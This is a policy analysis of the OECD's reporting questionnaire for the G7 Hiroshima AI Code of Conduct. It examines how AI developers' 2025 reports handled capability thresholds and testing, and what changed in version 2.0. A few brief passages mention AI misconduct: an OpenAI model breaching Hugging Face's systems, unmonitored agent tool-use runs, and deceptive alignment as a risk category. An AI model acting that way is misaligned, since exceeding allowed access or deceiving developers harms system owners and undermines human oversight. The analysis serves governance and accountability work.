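Four of the six organisations in the last row were worried about disclosing confidential information. Some participants wanted the option of contributing only to overall results instead of publishing their answers. The G7 did not allow this, and full publication makes the questionnaire much more useful to outsiders. Version 1 was less helpful on definitions. In the draft, the OECD had asked organisations how they define risks such as unreasonable ones, and it kept that question almost unchanged without explaining what "unreasonable" means.

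After the pilot, the G7 planned to compare the draft with existing AI reporting frameworks and shorten it where they overlapped, while keeping it in line with the Code. The OECD and the French government presented the reporting framework on 7 February 2025, as part of the AI Action Summit in Paris.

### Seven sections and 39 questions

The pilot draft, the OECD's *Reporting Framework for the International Code of Conduct* (2024), followed the Code action by action and quoted each action above the questions about it. The final version, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, groups the questions by theme.

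| Section | Questions | Actions covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Finding and evaluating risks | 8 | 1, 4, 6, 10 |
| 2. Managing risks and securing information | 8 | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 11 |
| 3. Transparency reporting | 5 | 3, 4, 5, 10, 11 |
| 4. Governance and incidents | 8 | 2, 4, 5, 10, 11 |
| 5. Marking AI-generated content | 2 | 7, 10 |
| 6. Research and investment in safety | 4 | 1, 7, 8 |
| 7. Human and global interests | 4 | 9 |

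Grouping by theme removed repetition, but it made the reports harder to check against the Code. The OECD links the actions to whole sections rather than single questions, so a reader who wants to know how a company follows Action 6, on security, has to search its answers to 16 questions. In the draft, all six security questions were under one heading.

The new version is also longer than its 39 questions suggest, because many of them combine several questions. Counted separately, they come to more than 50. In question 1e, for example, the OECD asks whether the organisation uses risk metrics, whether a wide range of people can report incidents to it, and whether it rewards those who report weaknesses. A company can fill in the answer box by writing only about its metrics.

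Only one question asks for just a yes or no. The others allow answers of any length, but 17 of them also open with a yes-or-no question. Bogen and colleagues blame this format for some of the vagueness in the reports, because organisations could confirm that they had a practice without explaining it. Companies also told the OECD that they weren't sure whether to describe the whole organisation or particular systems, or whether to answer as a developer or a deployer.

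### What happened to Actions 1, 3 and 5

The eight questions below cover most of what the Code says about finding risks, reporting on systems and publishing policies.

| Question | Basis in the Code | What the OECD asks | Change since the pilot draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Action 1: systems should not pose "unreasonable risks" | How the organisation defines or classifies risks, "such as unreasonable risks" | Hardly any |
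| 1b | Action 1: find and assess risks across the lifecycle, with attention to seven kinds | How it identifies and evaluates vulnerabilities, incidents, emerging risks and misuse | No reference to the seven kinds |
| 1c | Action 1: tests at several checkpoints; Action 3: red-teaming results | How it tests whether a system is fit to leave development | No question about checkpoints |
| 2a | Action 1: appropriate mitigation | What steps it takes against risks across the lifecycle | Hardly any |
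| 2b | Action 1: tests should inform what developers do about risks | How tests inform its response to risks | "Does" became "how" |
| 3a | Action 3: transparency reports | Whether it publishes clear reports, how often it updates them, how it covers new releases and what they contain | "How" became "does" |
| 4a | Action 5: adopt risk-management policies and update them | How it has built risk management into its governance, and when it updates its policies | The draft asked which policies it had |
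| 4c | Action 5: publish the policies | Whether and how it communicates them to users or the public | No request for references |

The change to question 1b is the most serious. In the draft, the OECD asked how an organisation identifies the risks named in Action 1 and listed those risks above the question. If a developer had never tested whether its models could help with biological weapons, readers could have seen that its answer left out a listed risk. In version 1, the same developer can write about misuse in general. Saeri and colleagues recommend that companies state which AI risks they face and which measures address them, and the draft came closer to this than version 1 does.

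The question on checkpoints, which the OECD dropped from the draft, was the only one about when evaluations take place. An honest answer might have been "once, two weeks before release", which a critic could have used. On timing, version 1 has only the phrase "throughout the AI lifecycle", which an organisation can repeat in its answer. The OECD also asked in the draft what metrics an organisation uses for quantitative evaluation, but in version 1 it asks whether the organisation uses any and "with what caveats". These changes are dilution by the test set out earlier, because they removed details that an outsider could have examined.

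Other changes made the questionnaire more demanding. The draft had a yes-or-no question about testing in secure environments, followed by a box for details. In version 1, the OECD asks when tests take place in such environments, "if at all, and how". It also added a question about where training data come from, including the work of the people who label them, and another about research to reduce social and environmental risks. The draft had covered only research to increase the benefits.

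### Why was there no question about thresholds?

The OECD's draft and version 1 contain no questions about capability thresholds, what an organisation does when a test goes badly, or who can stop a release. Question 2b comes closest. If tests showed that a model gives beginners real help with a biological weapon, the developer could answer 2b by writing that its safety team reviews all results and strengthens safeguards where necessary. That answer would be complete under the OECD's rules, even though it doesn't state what result would delay a release.

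Bogen and colleagues suggest more specific points for organisations to cover, such as who decides in high-risk situations, how staff escalate problems, whether safety teams are independent of commercial pressure, and what the board oversees. Companies that already have such procedures could describe them in a few sentences.

The omission of thresholds is striking because companies' frameworks were due just as the questionnaire opened. At Seoul, nine months earlier, the companies had promised to publish them by the Paris summit. Several of the signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, were on the task force. Six organisations in the pilot had also raised the Seoul commitments with the OECD, but they wanted closer alignment so that the report would be easier to fill in. Nothing in the OECD's summary suggests that they wanted a question about thresholds.

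The OECD gave no reason in its report on the pilot. The most likely reason is that its job was to monitor the Code. The Code has no thresholds, and the G7 wanted the revised questionnaire to stay in line with it. The Hiroshima Code and the Seoul commitments had also developed separately. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024), a paper on what developers should disclose before release, noted that the Seoul signatories had not signed up to the Hiroshima Code.

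Another possible reason is that thresholds would mean little to a telephone company or a consulting firm, but this isn't convincing on its own, because the OECD asked every organisation how it protects model weights and many have no weights to protect. The wish for a shorter form doesn't explain much either, since a company that had just published its thresholds could have answered with a link.

There is no public evidence that anyone objected to a question about thresholds, but the pilot answers are confidential. The largest developers on the task force had little reason to keep the subject out, as they had already promised to publish thresholds. Companies without thresholds had more to lose from such a question.

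The draft came close to the subject once, after the questions on Action 1, where the OECD invited links to public documents, including "responsible scaling policies". This is the name of Anthropic's framework, but in 2024 many people used it for all such documents. Version 1 has no such invitation, but the OECD removed the boxes for documents under all eleven actions, so it was probably simplifying the form rather than avoiding these policies in particular. Developers of highly capable models still described their thresholds, according to the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, but a company that preferred not to could stay silent without leaving a box empty.

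### Who could report, and what the OECD checked

An organisation could report if it was based in a member country of the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or in another jurisdiction that had adopted the OECD's AI recommendation. Bogen and colleagues point out that this excluded organisations from 13 countries whose governments had joined the Hiroshima process's Friends Group, including Indonesia, Nigeria, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates. G42, one of the twelve companies whose frontier safety frameworks METR compared, is based in the United Arab Emirates. It could not report on its policy, which included thresholds, even though a school in an eligible country could take part.

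The G7 had written the Code for the most advanced models, but the OECD opened the reporting to almost anyone who develops or deploys AI. Bogen and colleagues write that the OECD defined advanced AI systems, for this purpose, as machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. Spam filters, for example, meet this definition.

The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* sets out the submission rules. The law firm Covington had described the main ones on its blog, Inside Global Tech, when version 1 opened. Organisations must answer every question and confirm that their answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge. The OECD then checks that the organisation is eligible, that no answer is missing and that the links work. It does not check whether the answers are true or whether the practices described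 are good. Saeri and colleagues therefore call the reports "voluntary, self-attested and unverified".

The OECD publishes each report in full. It also lists organisations that commit to the Code and complete the questionnaire, with their logos, under a Hiroshima brand. The OECD states that the listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance. Customers who see the brand on a company's website may not know this, and the brand benefits a company most when its customers are unaware of it.

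Under the rules, organisations have to report at least every 12 months, although at the launch the OECD said only that they were "welcome" to update their reports annually. The OECD may remove an organisation from the list if it:

- turns out not to be based in an eligible jurisdiction;
- has not reported for more than a year;
- ignores a request for further information;
- acted in a way that does not match its report, or knowingly gave inaccurate information.

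The last ground for removal is the only one that concerns what an organisation does. It could apply if a journalist or a former employee showed that a company had skipped tests it claimed to run. But the OECD doesn't look for such cases itself, and the rules don't specify who would decide them. The rules also make vague answers safer. One untested model would contradict a company's report that outside experts test every major model before release, but hardly anything could contradict a report that it uses outside experts where appropriate.

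The OECD may also ask for supporting information that it will not publish. For example, it could request a red-teaming report from a company that doesn't want competitors to see its methods. But it has little reason to ask, because it has ruled out assessing the substance of reports.

### Business views on the burden

Business at OECD, which represents employers' and industry federations at the organisation, issued its *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* on 14 April 2025, the day before the first reports were due. It called the questionnaire a "promising potential tool" for coherent global governance. It welcomed a common format for companies to share what they do, and stressed that this would be voluntary, "at the discretion of individual organizations". It also supported interoperability, meaning that a company operating in several countries could use much the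 same practices and documents in each.

Companies wanted this because they were getting more and more requests for similar information. Brookings' *On the Road to the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) records a January 2026 event at which David Weller of Google complained that governments were pursuing the same goals in very different ways. Amanda Craig of Microsoft praised the OECD for designing the questionnaire from the start to connect with existing risk-management practices.

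The OECD answered the charge of duplication by pointing to the same interoperability. It wrote in *How the G7's new AI reporting framework could shape the future* that aligning the questionnaire with other risk-management systems "reduces redundancy in reporting requirements". This is true only if somebody accepts the report in place of another document. The OECD could make its questions resemble those of other schemes, but it couldn't excuse a company from answering both. Audrey Plonk, a deputy director at the OECD, acknowledged this at the Brookings event. She hoped governments planning voluntary schemes would "use this framework instead of creating new things", and said Japan had done a little of this.

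For small firms, the problem was mostly finding the staff and the information. Bogen and colleagues found that some lacked people with the policy knowledge they needed, and that firms building on other companies' models often could not see how those models were trained. Large firms could also struggle to gather information. Phil Dawson of Armilla AI, an insurer that also evaluates AI systems, said at the same event that the employee who asked for an evaluation often lacked the necessary information because it was spread across the company.

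The open questions added to organisations' work because they had to decide for themselves what to include and how to present it. Some people told Bogen and colleagues that this could discourage companies from taking part. *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) drew on interviews with participating organisations. A University of Tokyo presentation of the same research lists eleven of them, seven Japanese and four American, and covers ambiguous and misunderstood questions. More exact questions might therefore have saved companies time and given readers better answers.

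According to the OECD, participating companies strongly opposed any ranking of the reports, because it could punish honesty and deter others from joining. The objection is reasonable, since nobody checks the reports and a ranking might reward the company that writes most confidently. But the OECD had promised comparable information, and a customer choosing between two suppliers needs to know which one manages its risks better. An independent check of the answers would have met the companies' objection more directly than a ban on rankings, though it would also have cost them more. The OECD instead concentrated on making the form easier to fill in, and later presented version 2.0 as "streamlined".

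## What did developers report in the first round?

In 2025, 25 organisations, including five leading AI developers, answered the OECD's 39 questions. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon described capability thresholds, although the OECD did not ask for them. Anthropic mostly referred readers to its own website.

### Who reported, and when

Published counts of first-round reports range from 19 to 25 because reports kept arriving for more than ten months. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* lists the first 19 organisations. *How are AI developers managing risks?*, by Perset and Fialho Esposito, analysed 20 reports for the OECD in September 2025. The dates in the OECD's *Browse Reports* account for these counts and the later ones.

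| Total | Date reached | Latest arrivals | Who worked with this total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 23 April 2025 | Rakuten | OECD, in its announcement; University of Tokyo |
| 20 | 28 May 2025 | TELUS Digital | Perset and Fialho Esposito |
| 24 | 18 November 2025 | Milestone, Amazon, Hitachi, ABEJA | Bogen and colleagues |
| 25 | 29 December 2025 | Infosys | CAIDP, in May 2026 |

Five of the 25 reports arrived after the 2025 analysis came out, so the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* is wrong to say that the analysis covered all 25.

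All thirteen companies that the OECD named at the launch kept their pledge to report, although Amazon did not report until 31 October, six and a half months after the deadline. Bogen and colleagues found that, of the first 24 organisations to report, nine were Japanese, seven were American, and 18 had at least 250 employees. No organisation from France, Italy or the United Kingdom, all G7 members, reported in 2025.

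Meta, xAI and Mistral AI are the most notable developers that haven't reported. Meta and Mistral served on the task force that advised on the questions, but neither has submitted a report. Of the twelve companies whose frontier safety frameworks METR compared, only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI reported in 2025. Cohere followed in 2026. Magic, Meta, Naver, Nvidia and xAI hadn't reported by late November 2026, and the OECD's eligibility rules excluded G42.

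All five companies that reported in 2025 have thresholds in their frameworks. The three without any (Cohere, Naver and Nvidia) did not report that year. These numbers are too small to prove that companies without thresholds avoided the questionnaire, but the reports alone make thresholds seem more common in the industry than they are.

### Thresholds that nobody had asked for

Companies with thresholds had an answer ready for question 1a, on how they define or classify risks, and four of them used it.

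OpenAI published its answers on 15 April. Its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) repeats the company's rule that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risks before it releases a High model or develops a Critical one further. The answer doesn't define either level, so a reader needs OpenAI's own framework to learn how dangerous a High model is. The company then describes a second, much broader system that sorts risks into those it can accept, those it must reduce and those it can't accept. It also lists eight areas of concern, which range from help with chemical attacks to privacy and bias. The company doesn't explain how the two systems relate.

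Google's thresholds are its Critical Capability Levels. In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), Google distinguishes levels for misuse by people from levels for deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' goals. Under question 1b, on how it finds risks, Google says it runs "early warning evaluations" with an alert threshold that is set to trigger before a model reaches a critical level.

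Google writes that it may test more often or move its alert if the safety buffer between the alert and the danger level becomes too small. Suppose a company considers a model dangerous once it scores 80 on a test of hacking skill, and sets its alert at 65. If its models gain about 10 points between rounds of testing, a model that scores just under 65 should reach about 75 in the next round, which is still below the danger level. If progress speeds up to 20 points a round, the same model could reach 85 before anyone tests it again. Google gives no scores or testing interval, so outsiders can't work out how large its buffer is.

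Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) covers three model abilities: giving significant help with weapons of mass destruction, giving significant help with highly disruptive cyberattacks, and doing expert-level work, including AI research, without human help. If a model poses low or medium risk in these areas, Microsoft may release it with appropriate safeguards. High or critical risk requires further review and stronger measures. If Microsoft finds a risk that it can't sufficiently reduce, it "will pause development and deployment" until its methods can do so. OpenAI's rule for Critical models implies a similar halt, but Microsoft is the only one of the five to promise a pause explicitly under question 1a.

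Amazon writes in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) that it puts "appropriate safeguards" in place before it releases any model that reaches one of its Critical Capability Thresholds. It refers readers to its framework for the thresholds. Amazon explains in that document that the framework is consistent with its endorsement of the Seoul commitments. So a promise made in Seoul became company policy, and Amazon then reported that policy under the Hiroshima Code.

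The OECD was familiar with the companies' risk thresholds. Its *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, which draws on the Paris summit where the questionnaire opened, discusses them and reports that OECD staff had recently surveyed experts. But this work had no visible effect on the first questionnaire.

### Anthropic's ten pages

Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) does not contain the word "threshold". More than 30 of its 39 answers only direct readers to other pages, mostly sections of the company's Transparency Hub. These include the answers to questions 1a, 1b and 2b. For 4c, on whether and how a company communicates its risk-management policies, Anthropic directed readers to the section of the hub that links to its Responsible Scaling Policy. Yet Anthropic's framework scored highest in the comparison by Stelling and colleagues.

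The OECD allowed companies to link to their policies, and doing so has some advantages. An expert would rather read the policy than a paraphrase of it, and a company that describes the same rule in two places may forget to update one of them.

But a company can change a linked page after submitting its report. In April 2025, Anthropic still promised to hold back dangerous models, a promise it has since withdrawn. If it had copied that promise into its report, the OECD's website would hold a dated record that readers could compare with the company's next report. Instead, they have to go through old versions of the policy. Bogen and colleagues recommend that organisations answer in the report itself, even if they copy and paste the text, and briefly explain any link they add.

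Anthropic wrote a little more under a few questions. For example, it reported that all new employees learn about the Responsible Scaling Policy when they join.

### What happens after a test?

Question 2b, on how tests inform the response to risks, was the natural place to explain what follows when a model crosses a threshold.

| Company | 1b: How does it find risks? | 2b: What do test results lead to? |
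|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Tests of dangerous abilities, red-teaming, monitoring for misuse | Retraining, product safeguards, decisions on release |
| Google | Early warning evaluations, user feedback, outside testers where needed | No particular action named |
| Microsoft | Threat modelling, red-teaming, automated measurement | Help in choosing safeguards and checking that they work |
| Amazon | Benchmarks, red-teaming, studies with people | "Actionable insights" for safeguards, with a reference to the framework |
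| Anthropic | Directions to three sections of its website | Directions to one section of its website |

OpenAI came closest to a full answer. It wrote that test results can affect "deployment gating decisions", meaning decisions about whether to release a model, and that it sets priorities by impact, feasibility and its risk thresholds. But it didn't mention the High and Critical levels again or say who decides. Microsoft gave an example from its testing of audio models but left out the four risk levels it had described under 1a. Google wrote that red-teaming looks for weaknesses but didn't say what it does with the results.

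This is partly because the OECD's form put the classification of risks and the response to them in different sections, so a company could describe its thresholds in the first and discuss testing in general terms in the second. Readers of Google's report, for instance, have to combine 1a (critical levels), 1b (alerts) and 2a (safeguards) to see how the framework works.

Some companies also described testing at several checkpoints, although the OECD had dropped its question about this. OpenAI reported that it makes an initial risk assessment before development, tests repeatedly during development, evaluates safety before release, and monitors afterwards. Amazon said it tests models during training, before release, and before any major update that could make them much more capable. An outsider could check whether Amazon follows this rule by comparing the dates of its updates and tests, if Amazon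 also published the test dates.

Most of the figures in the reports measure effort. OpenAI wrote that more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries, speaking 45 languages between them, had examined its model GPT-4o. Google wrote that some of the outside groups testing Gemini 1.5 worked full-time and others one or two days a week. These details help, because a team with two days will find less than one with two months. But in these answers neither company reports how many attacks succeeded, and OpenAI refers readers to a separate document for more on GPT-4o. Across the 24 reports, Bogen and colleagues likewise found that organisations described their testing but rarely gave error rates or benchmark results. Most also failed to distinguish clearly between measures already in place and those they were planning or trying out.

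### Did the reports match the companies' frameworks?

OpenAI published its report on the day it issued version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, and the report combines elements of the new version and the old one. The rule that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" risks comes from version 2. The scorecard of "post-mitigation risk", meaning the risk that remains once safeguards are in place, comes from the first version, from December 2023. The report also lists "model autonomy" among the risks OpenAI tests for, although this was a main category only in the first version. Readers would have had to compare both frameworks to know which rules applied that week.

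Google's answers matched the framework Google DeepMind had published in February 2025, but went out of date in September, when version 3.0 of the framework added a threshold for harmful manipulation. Microsoft's description also matched its framework at the time. Anthropic's report included almost nothing from its policy, so there was little in the report that could contradict it.

Some passages suggest that companies assembled their reports from existing documents. Under question 1c, Amazon writes "In this service card, we provide an overview of our methodology", using its name for its own product documentation. The first two bullet points in Microsoft's 60-page report repeat the same paragraph. The OECD publishes reports as submitted, so it would not have corrected either error. Reusing text makes contradictions between a company's documents less likely, but it also means that the questionnaire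 produced less new information than the page counts suggest.

An accurate answer can still mislead if it is general enough. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that it checks advanced AI agents through "unified monitoring pipelines" that work in real time. Some runs in which its models used tools went unmonitored until the summer of 2026. This doesn't contradict the report, which never said that the pipelines covered every agent, but someone who read it in 2025 could not have known about the gap.

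The organisations were supposed to report every year. No organisation on the OECD's list published a second report until 2 October 2026, when the OECD put 31 reports online at once, all based on the second version of the questionnaire. By late November 2026, 16 of the 25 organisations from the first round had reported again, among them Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, NTT and OpenAI. The other nine include Amazon, SoftBank and AI21. Amazon's report is now more than a year old and SoftBank's more than a year and a half. The OECD could remove both companies from the list under its rules, but it still shows their reports.

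### Organisations that don't build frontier models

The report from the Japanese telephone company NTT is 12 pages long. Bogen and colleagues describe the reports from telecommunications operators and IT service firms as thorough and methodical, but with little about dangers specific to AI, such as those of frontier models. These companies fitted AI into their existing risk management, which included ethics committees, security rules and legal review.

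That isn't necessarily a failing. A telephone company that uses a chatbot to answer questions about bills needs to know whether the chatbot reveals customers' addresses, and its existing privacy office may be well suited to check. It would gain little from a threshold for biological weapons. But if the company adapts a powerful model and offers it to the public, it faces some of the developer's problems, and an ethics committee that has never dealt with those problems may not notice them.

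TELUS Digital, a Canadian technology services company, marked several sections "not applicable" because it doesn't deploy advanced AI systems. Its report still runs to 43 pages, the second-longest after Microsoft's by Bogen and colleagues' count. The shortest report, at nine pages, comes from Data Privacy and AI, a German consulting firm with fewer than ten employees. The firm doesn't develop AI, so it used the questionnaire to describe how it advises clients.

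Small developers often wrote in detail about testing, which they know well, and much less about who is in charge. A few used their reports partly to advertise their skill in meeting standards. For a little-known firm, appearing alongside Google on the OECD's website may be the main reason to take part.

"Not applicable" is a better answer than a page of general principles, because it tells readers where they needn't look. Such answers also show that the number of reports is a poor measure of how developers use the Code. Bogen and colleagues classed only eight of the 24 organisations as writing mainly as developers and six as writing mainly as deployers. The rest mixed the two roles or took another approach.

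### What three studies found

The University of Tokyo researchers interviewed people at 11 of the first 19 organisations in April and May 2025, usually those who had written the reports. The interviews took about 30 to 45 minutes per company. The researchers promised anonymity and asked for personal rather than official views. In June they discussed the results at a meeting with most of the interviewees, along with officials and academics. The other studies worked mainly from the published reports.

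| Study | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| University of Tokyo, July 2025 | 11 interviews and a meeting | All 11 companies are large |
| Perset and Fialho Esposito, September 2025 | 20 reports | Organisations describe themselves |
| Bogen and colleagues, January 2026 | 24 reports, 110 survey responses and further interviews | Respondents volunteered |

Bogen and colleagues recruited survey respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so people who already followed AI policy were more likely to answer. Even so, about half of the respondents had heard of the framework but did not know it in detail. Awareness must be far lower among the general public. Brookings, which published the study, receives donations from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and one of the ten authors has since moved to Amazon Web Services. The study is still fairly critical of how large developers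 reported.

The reports are hard to compare because they differ in scope, format and length. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten described both these and particular models, and one focused mainly on models. About a third relied heavily on links, and about a third referred back to their own earlier answers instead of answering each question separately. The reports ranged from nine to 60 pages, and half had 17 or fewer.

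Smaller organisations tended to answer in the report itself because they had fewer documents to link to. Some of the developers under the closest public scrutiny could have written the most, but they gave less detail and referred readers to their own websites. This makes sense for companies whose statements may be quoted by journalists or lawyers, though Bogen and colleagues call it a paradox.

The OECD (2025) gave a more positive account in its press release, announcing that leading developers "are taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. Its analysts had found only that developers reported taking such steps, and nobody had checked those reports. The OECD's summary of the findings is still useful on differences between companies. Firms that serve consumers tend to publish documents on their models, while those that sell to other businesses inform their customers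 through contracts. Many organisations work with academics and governments, but fewer work with civil society. Large firms are trying out watermarks and similar marks for AI-generated content, which few others have adopted. The summary mostly describes these patterns with words such as "most" and "common", so readers can't tell whether a practice occurs in 11 reports or in 19.

All three studies report benefits inside the organisations. To answer the questions, lawyers, engineers and managers had to agree on who was responsible for what, and some companies found gaps as they did so. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications presents this as one of the framework's main achievements. Some companies mostly rearranged what they had already published, while others had to write down practices for the first time. The Tokyo team's *Transparency and Integrity in HAIP Reporting Framework*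 (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) adds that Japanese companies had particular trouble getting internal approval, and that the work fell at the end of their financial year in March.

These benefits are plausible, because people who have to explain a procedure are likely to notice if they don't have one. But most of the evidence comes from people who had spent weeks on the reports and had reason to believe the work was worthwhile. Bogen and colleagues' survey asked reporting organisations whether the process had encouraged them to change their policies, but the study doesn't say how many said yes. None of the three studies identifies a model that a company tested more thoroughly or released later because of the questionnaire.

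### Should anyone rank the reports?

At the June 2025 meeting, the University of Tokyo researchers showed participants a set of criteria and a sample ranking of the reports. Some participants objected strongly. The researchers agreed with them and recommended treating a report as "credit for transparency efforts", without giving it an overall score.

The participants' best argument against ranking the companies is that they are too different. A firm that sells to other businesses may give its clients detailed test results in confidence and publish very little. A ranking based on public reports would place it below a firm that publishes more but tests less. The companies also wrote for different readers, including governments, customers, the general public and their own staff, who may need different information.

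The researchers also cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops working well once people aim for it. If a ranking gave points for the number of outside testers, a company could invite 200 people for an afternoon instead of ten for a month. A company that admitted a weakness might also score lower than one that kept quiet about the same weakness, which is what the participants meant when they warned the OECD that rankings would penalize honesty.

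The OECD's *G7 reporting framework*, however, names "comparability of risk mitigation measures" as one of its aims, and Business at OECD listed comparability among the benefits before the first deadline. Bogen and colleagues point out that a careful company gains little from reporting if outsiders can't see that it is more careful than its competitors. They add that companies may resist comparison because it would expose their gaps. A company with a good reason to oppose a ranking may therefore also have this self-interested one.

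Anthropic's report supports the participants' view. It would come close to the bottom of any ranking by detail, although the company had one of the most developed frameworks in the industry. Such a ranking would measure how much effort a company put into the questionnaire, which is a poor guide to how it handles a dangerous model.

But this argument applies only to a total score. Readers could still compare one fact at a time, such as whether a company sets thresholds, who can stop a release, or when outsiders last tested its models. They wouldn't need to decide how many points a threshold is worth compared with a privacy policy, and a business that reports to its clients in confidence could say so. To keep the answers accurate, Ema and colleagues suggest that government AI safety institutes help companies write their reports, that authorities and courts act against deceptive claims, and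 that journalists, academics and civil society groups look for false ones. Their work would be easier if companies gave the date and version of the policy behind each answer. OpenAI did not do this, although its report referred to two versions of its framework.

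## How did capability thresholds enter the questionnaire in 2026?

The OECD released version 2.0 of the questionnaire on 28 May 2026, with capability thresholds in its first question. It added them while opening the questionnaire to small firms and to organisations that only use AI. Most of these new respondents will never build a model that could help with a biological weapon.

### Roles, tick-boxes and agents

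In the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, an organisation first states whether it is a model developer, an application developer, a deployer or something else. It may tick several roles, and symbols beside each question show which roles should answer it. In the first round, companies had been unsure whether to answer as developers or deployers. Stating roles helps with this, but a company that trains models, sells applications and uses AI in its own offices can tick all three and still give a single answer to each question.

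Most questions now start with a list of tick boxes, often followed by space for a description. Bogen and colleagues had found that the open format of version 1 let very different organisations take part but made their reports hard to compare. OECD staff point out that readers can now count how many organisations report a practice and then read how each one carries it out. A tick alone proves little, since a company can tick "independent third-party red teaming" no matter how little time the testers had.

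The questionnaire's lists are often more specific than anything in the Code. The G7 asked only for testing in "secure environments", while the OECD now offers 15 measures to choose from, including limiting outbound internet access and disabling or simulating a model's most powerful functions during tests. These measures became topical within months, when an OpenAI model breached Hugging Face's systems.

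Version 2.0 has 31 numbered questions instead of 39, but it also has 43 lettered follow-ups, so it isn't shorter. It may well be quicker to complete, though, because many of the follow-ups apply only after a "yes" and ticking a box takes seconds.

The OECD now asks a separate question about AI agents, meaning systems that can plan and act by themselves or use tools. Organisations that build or use agents say whether they limit what the agents may do, let people interrupt them, monitor them and log their actions. Organisations can also tick "not currently implemented", which makes it easier to admit a gap. Elsewhere the OECD asks about risks from several agents interacting, and about telling users when an agent is buying something or sending a message on their behalf.

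| Subject | Version 1, 2025 | Version 2.0, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying risks | One open question | Boxes, one of them for capability thresholds, and an open question on when severe risks become unreasonable |
| Deciding on release | How tests show that a system is fit to leave development | Who decides, on what evidence, and with which approvals and safeguards |
| Finding risks | Open question | 17 practices to tick, with room for others |
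| AI agents | No question of their own | A question on controls, and boxes in several other places |
| Publishing risk-management policies | A question of its own | One box in a list, with a request for links |

### A box for thresholds

In question 1, organisations say how they define or classify AI risks. They can tick options for keeping their own list of risk categories, following an outside standard or consulting outsiders. Another option is for defining the stronger safety measures required once a model reaches "specific dangerous capability thresholds". The OECD gives three examples: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and dangerous autonomy.

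Under this wording, a company that runs dangerous-capability tests but decides case by case how to respond can't honestly tick the box, because its thresholds don't require anything. Nor can a company whose policy says only that it "may" apply safeguards. Readers of a version 1 report could easily miss that a developer had no thresholds, but in version 2.0 they can see that the box is empty.

But the company doesn't have to say where its thresholds lie. It may tick the box if it has a threshold for cyberattacks and none for weapons, since the three dangers are only examples. The OECD also hasn't restored the list of the Code's seven risks, which it dropped after the pilot. In version 2.0, the OECD never asks whether a developer has tested its models for a particular danger, such as help with biological weapons.

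A note to question 1 restores the conditions from the OECD's AI Principles that the G7 had left out of the Code, including foreseeable misuse. An organisation that considers misuse when classifying its risks will look at different cases from one that considers only intended use.

### Question 1A and the Seoul commitments

Question 1A is open-ended and compulsory. It asks how the organisation defines thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated", may be considered "unreasonable". The wording adapts the Seoul commitments, in which companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. The OECD replaced "intolerable" with the Code's word, "unreasonable", and made several other changes.

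| Point | Seoul commitments, 2024 | Question 1A, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | A model or system | Not stated |
| Verdict | The risk "would be deemed intolerable" | The risk "may be considered 'unreasonable'" |
| Examples | Specific situations in which the risk would be intolerable | The same, but optional |
| Measuring | Assess whether a model has crossed a threshold and how close it is | Nothing |
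| Outside input | From trusted actors, including home governments as appropriate | Nothing, though question 1 has a box for consulting outsiders on risk categories |
| If safeguards are not enough | In the extreme case, no development or deployment | Nothing, though organisations may explain how safeguards increase with capability |

"Unreasonable" could be stricter than "intolerable". Driving without a seat belt is unreasonable because wearing one is so easy, yet most people would tolerate the danger on a short trip. But "unreasonable" also leaves developers room to weigh the risk against the model's benefits, and neither the G7 nor the OECD has said how to do that. Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* describes an intolerable-risk threshold as "a measurable point" at which specific dangerous scenarios become possible. Question 1A doesn't require anything measurable,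 although companies agreed in a footnote to the Seoul text that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold.

The other differences arise partly because the Seoul text is a promise, while the questionnaire only collects information. The OECD can't oblige a company to stop developing a model, but it could have asked whether the company would stop and whether any of its models has already crossed a threshold. A company can answer 1A completely without disclosing that its newest model has crossed one.

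### The alternatives to a capability threshold

The OECD explains in a note to 1A that thresholds may differ with an organisation's role. Some are based on a model's capabilities, as in the Seoul commitments, and others on the severity of potential harm, judged by its impact, scale and reversibility.

The second kind is useful in a hospital, for example. Suppose the hospital uses AI to summarise 300 patient files a day, and one summary in 2,000, or about one a week, leaves out an allergy. Each omission affects only one patient, but the harm can be fatal and irreversible. The hospital might therefore decide that a doctor must check every summary that mentions medication, while a clerk may check the ones used for billing. It can set this threshold and its safeguard in advance without knowing anything about the model's abilities in biology.

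Severity alone is a poor guide for the developer of the underlying model. A pandemic would be severe, but the developer needs to know whether its model makes one more likely. To find out, it has to describe the ability that would raise the risk and test the model for it. A developer that answered 1A only by listing catastrophes it considers unacceptable would not have said when it will act.

The OECD also lets organisations without formal thresholds describe "the policies, decision criteria, or governance processes" they use instead. This is sensible for a firm with eight employees, but the option isn't limited to deployers or small firms, so the developer of a frontier model can use it too. The OECD could easily have restricted it, since every organisation has already stated its role. One more line asking model developers without thresholds to say so and explain why would have fixed this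 without adding work for anyone else.

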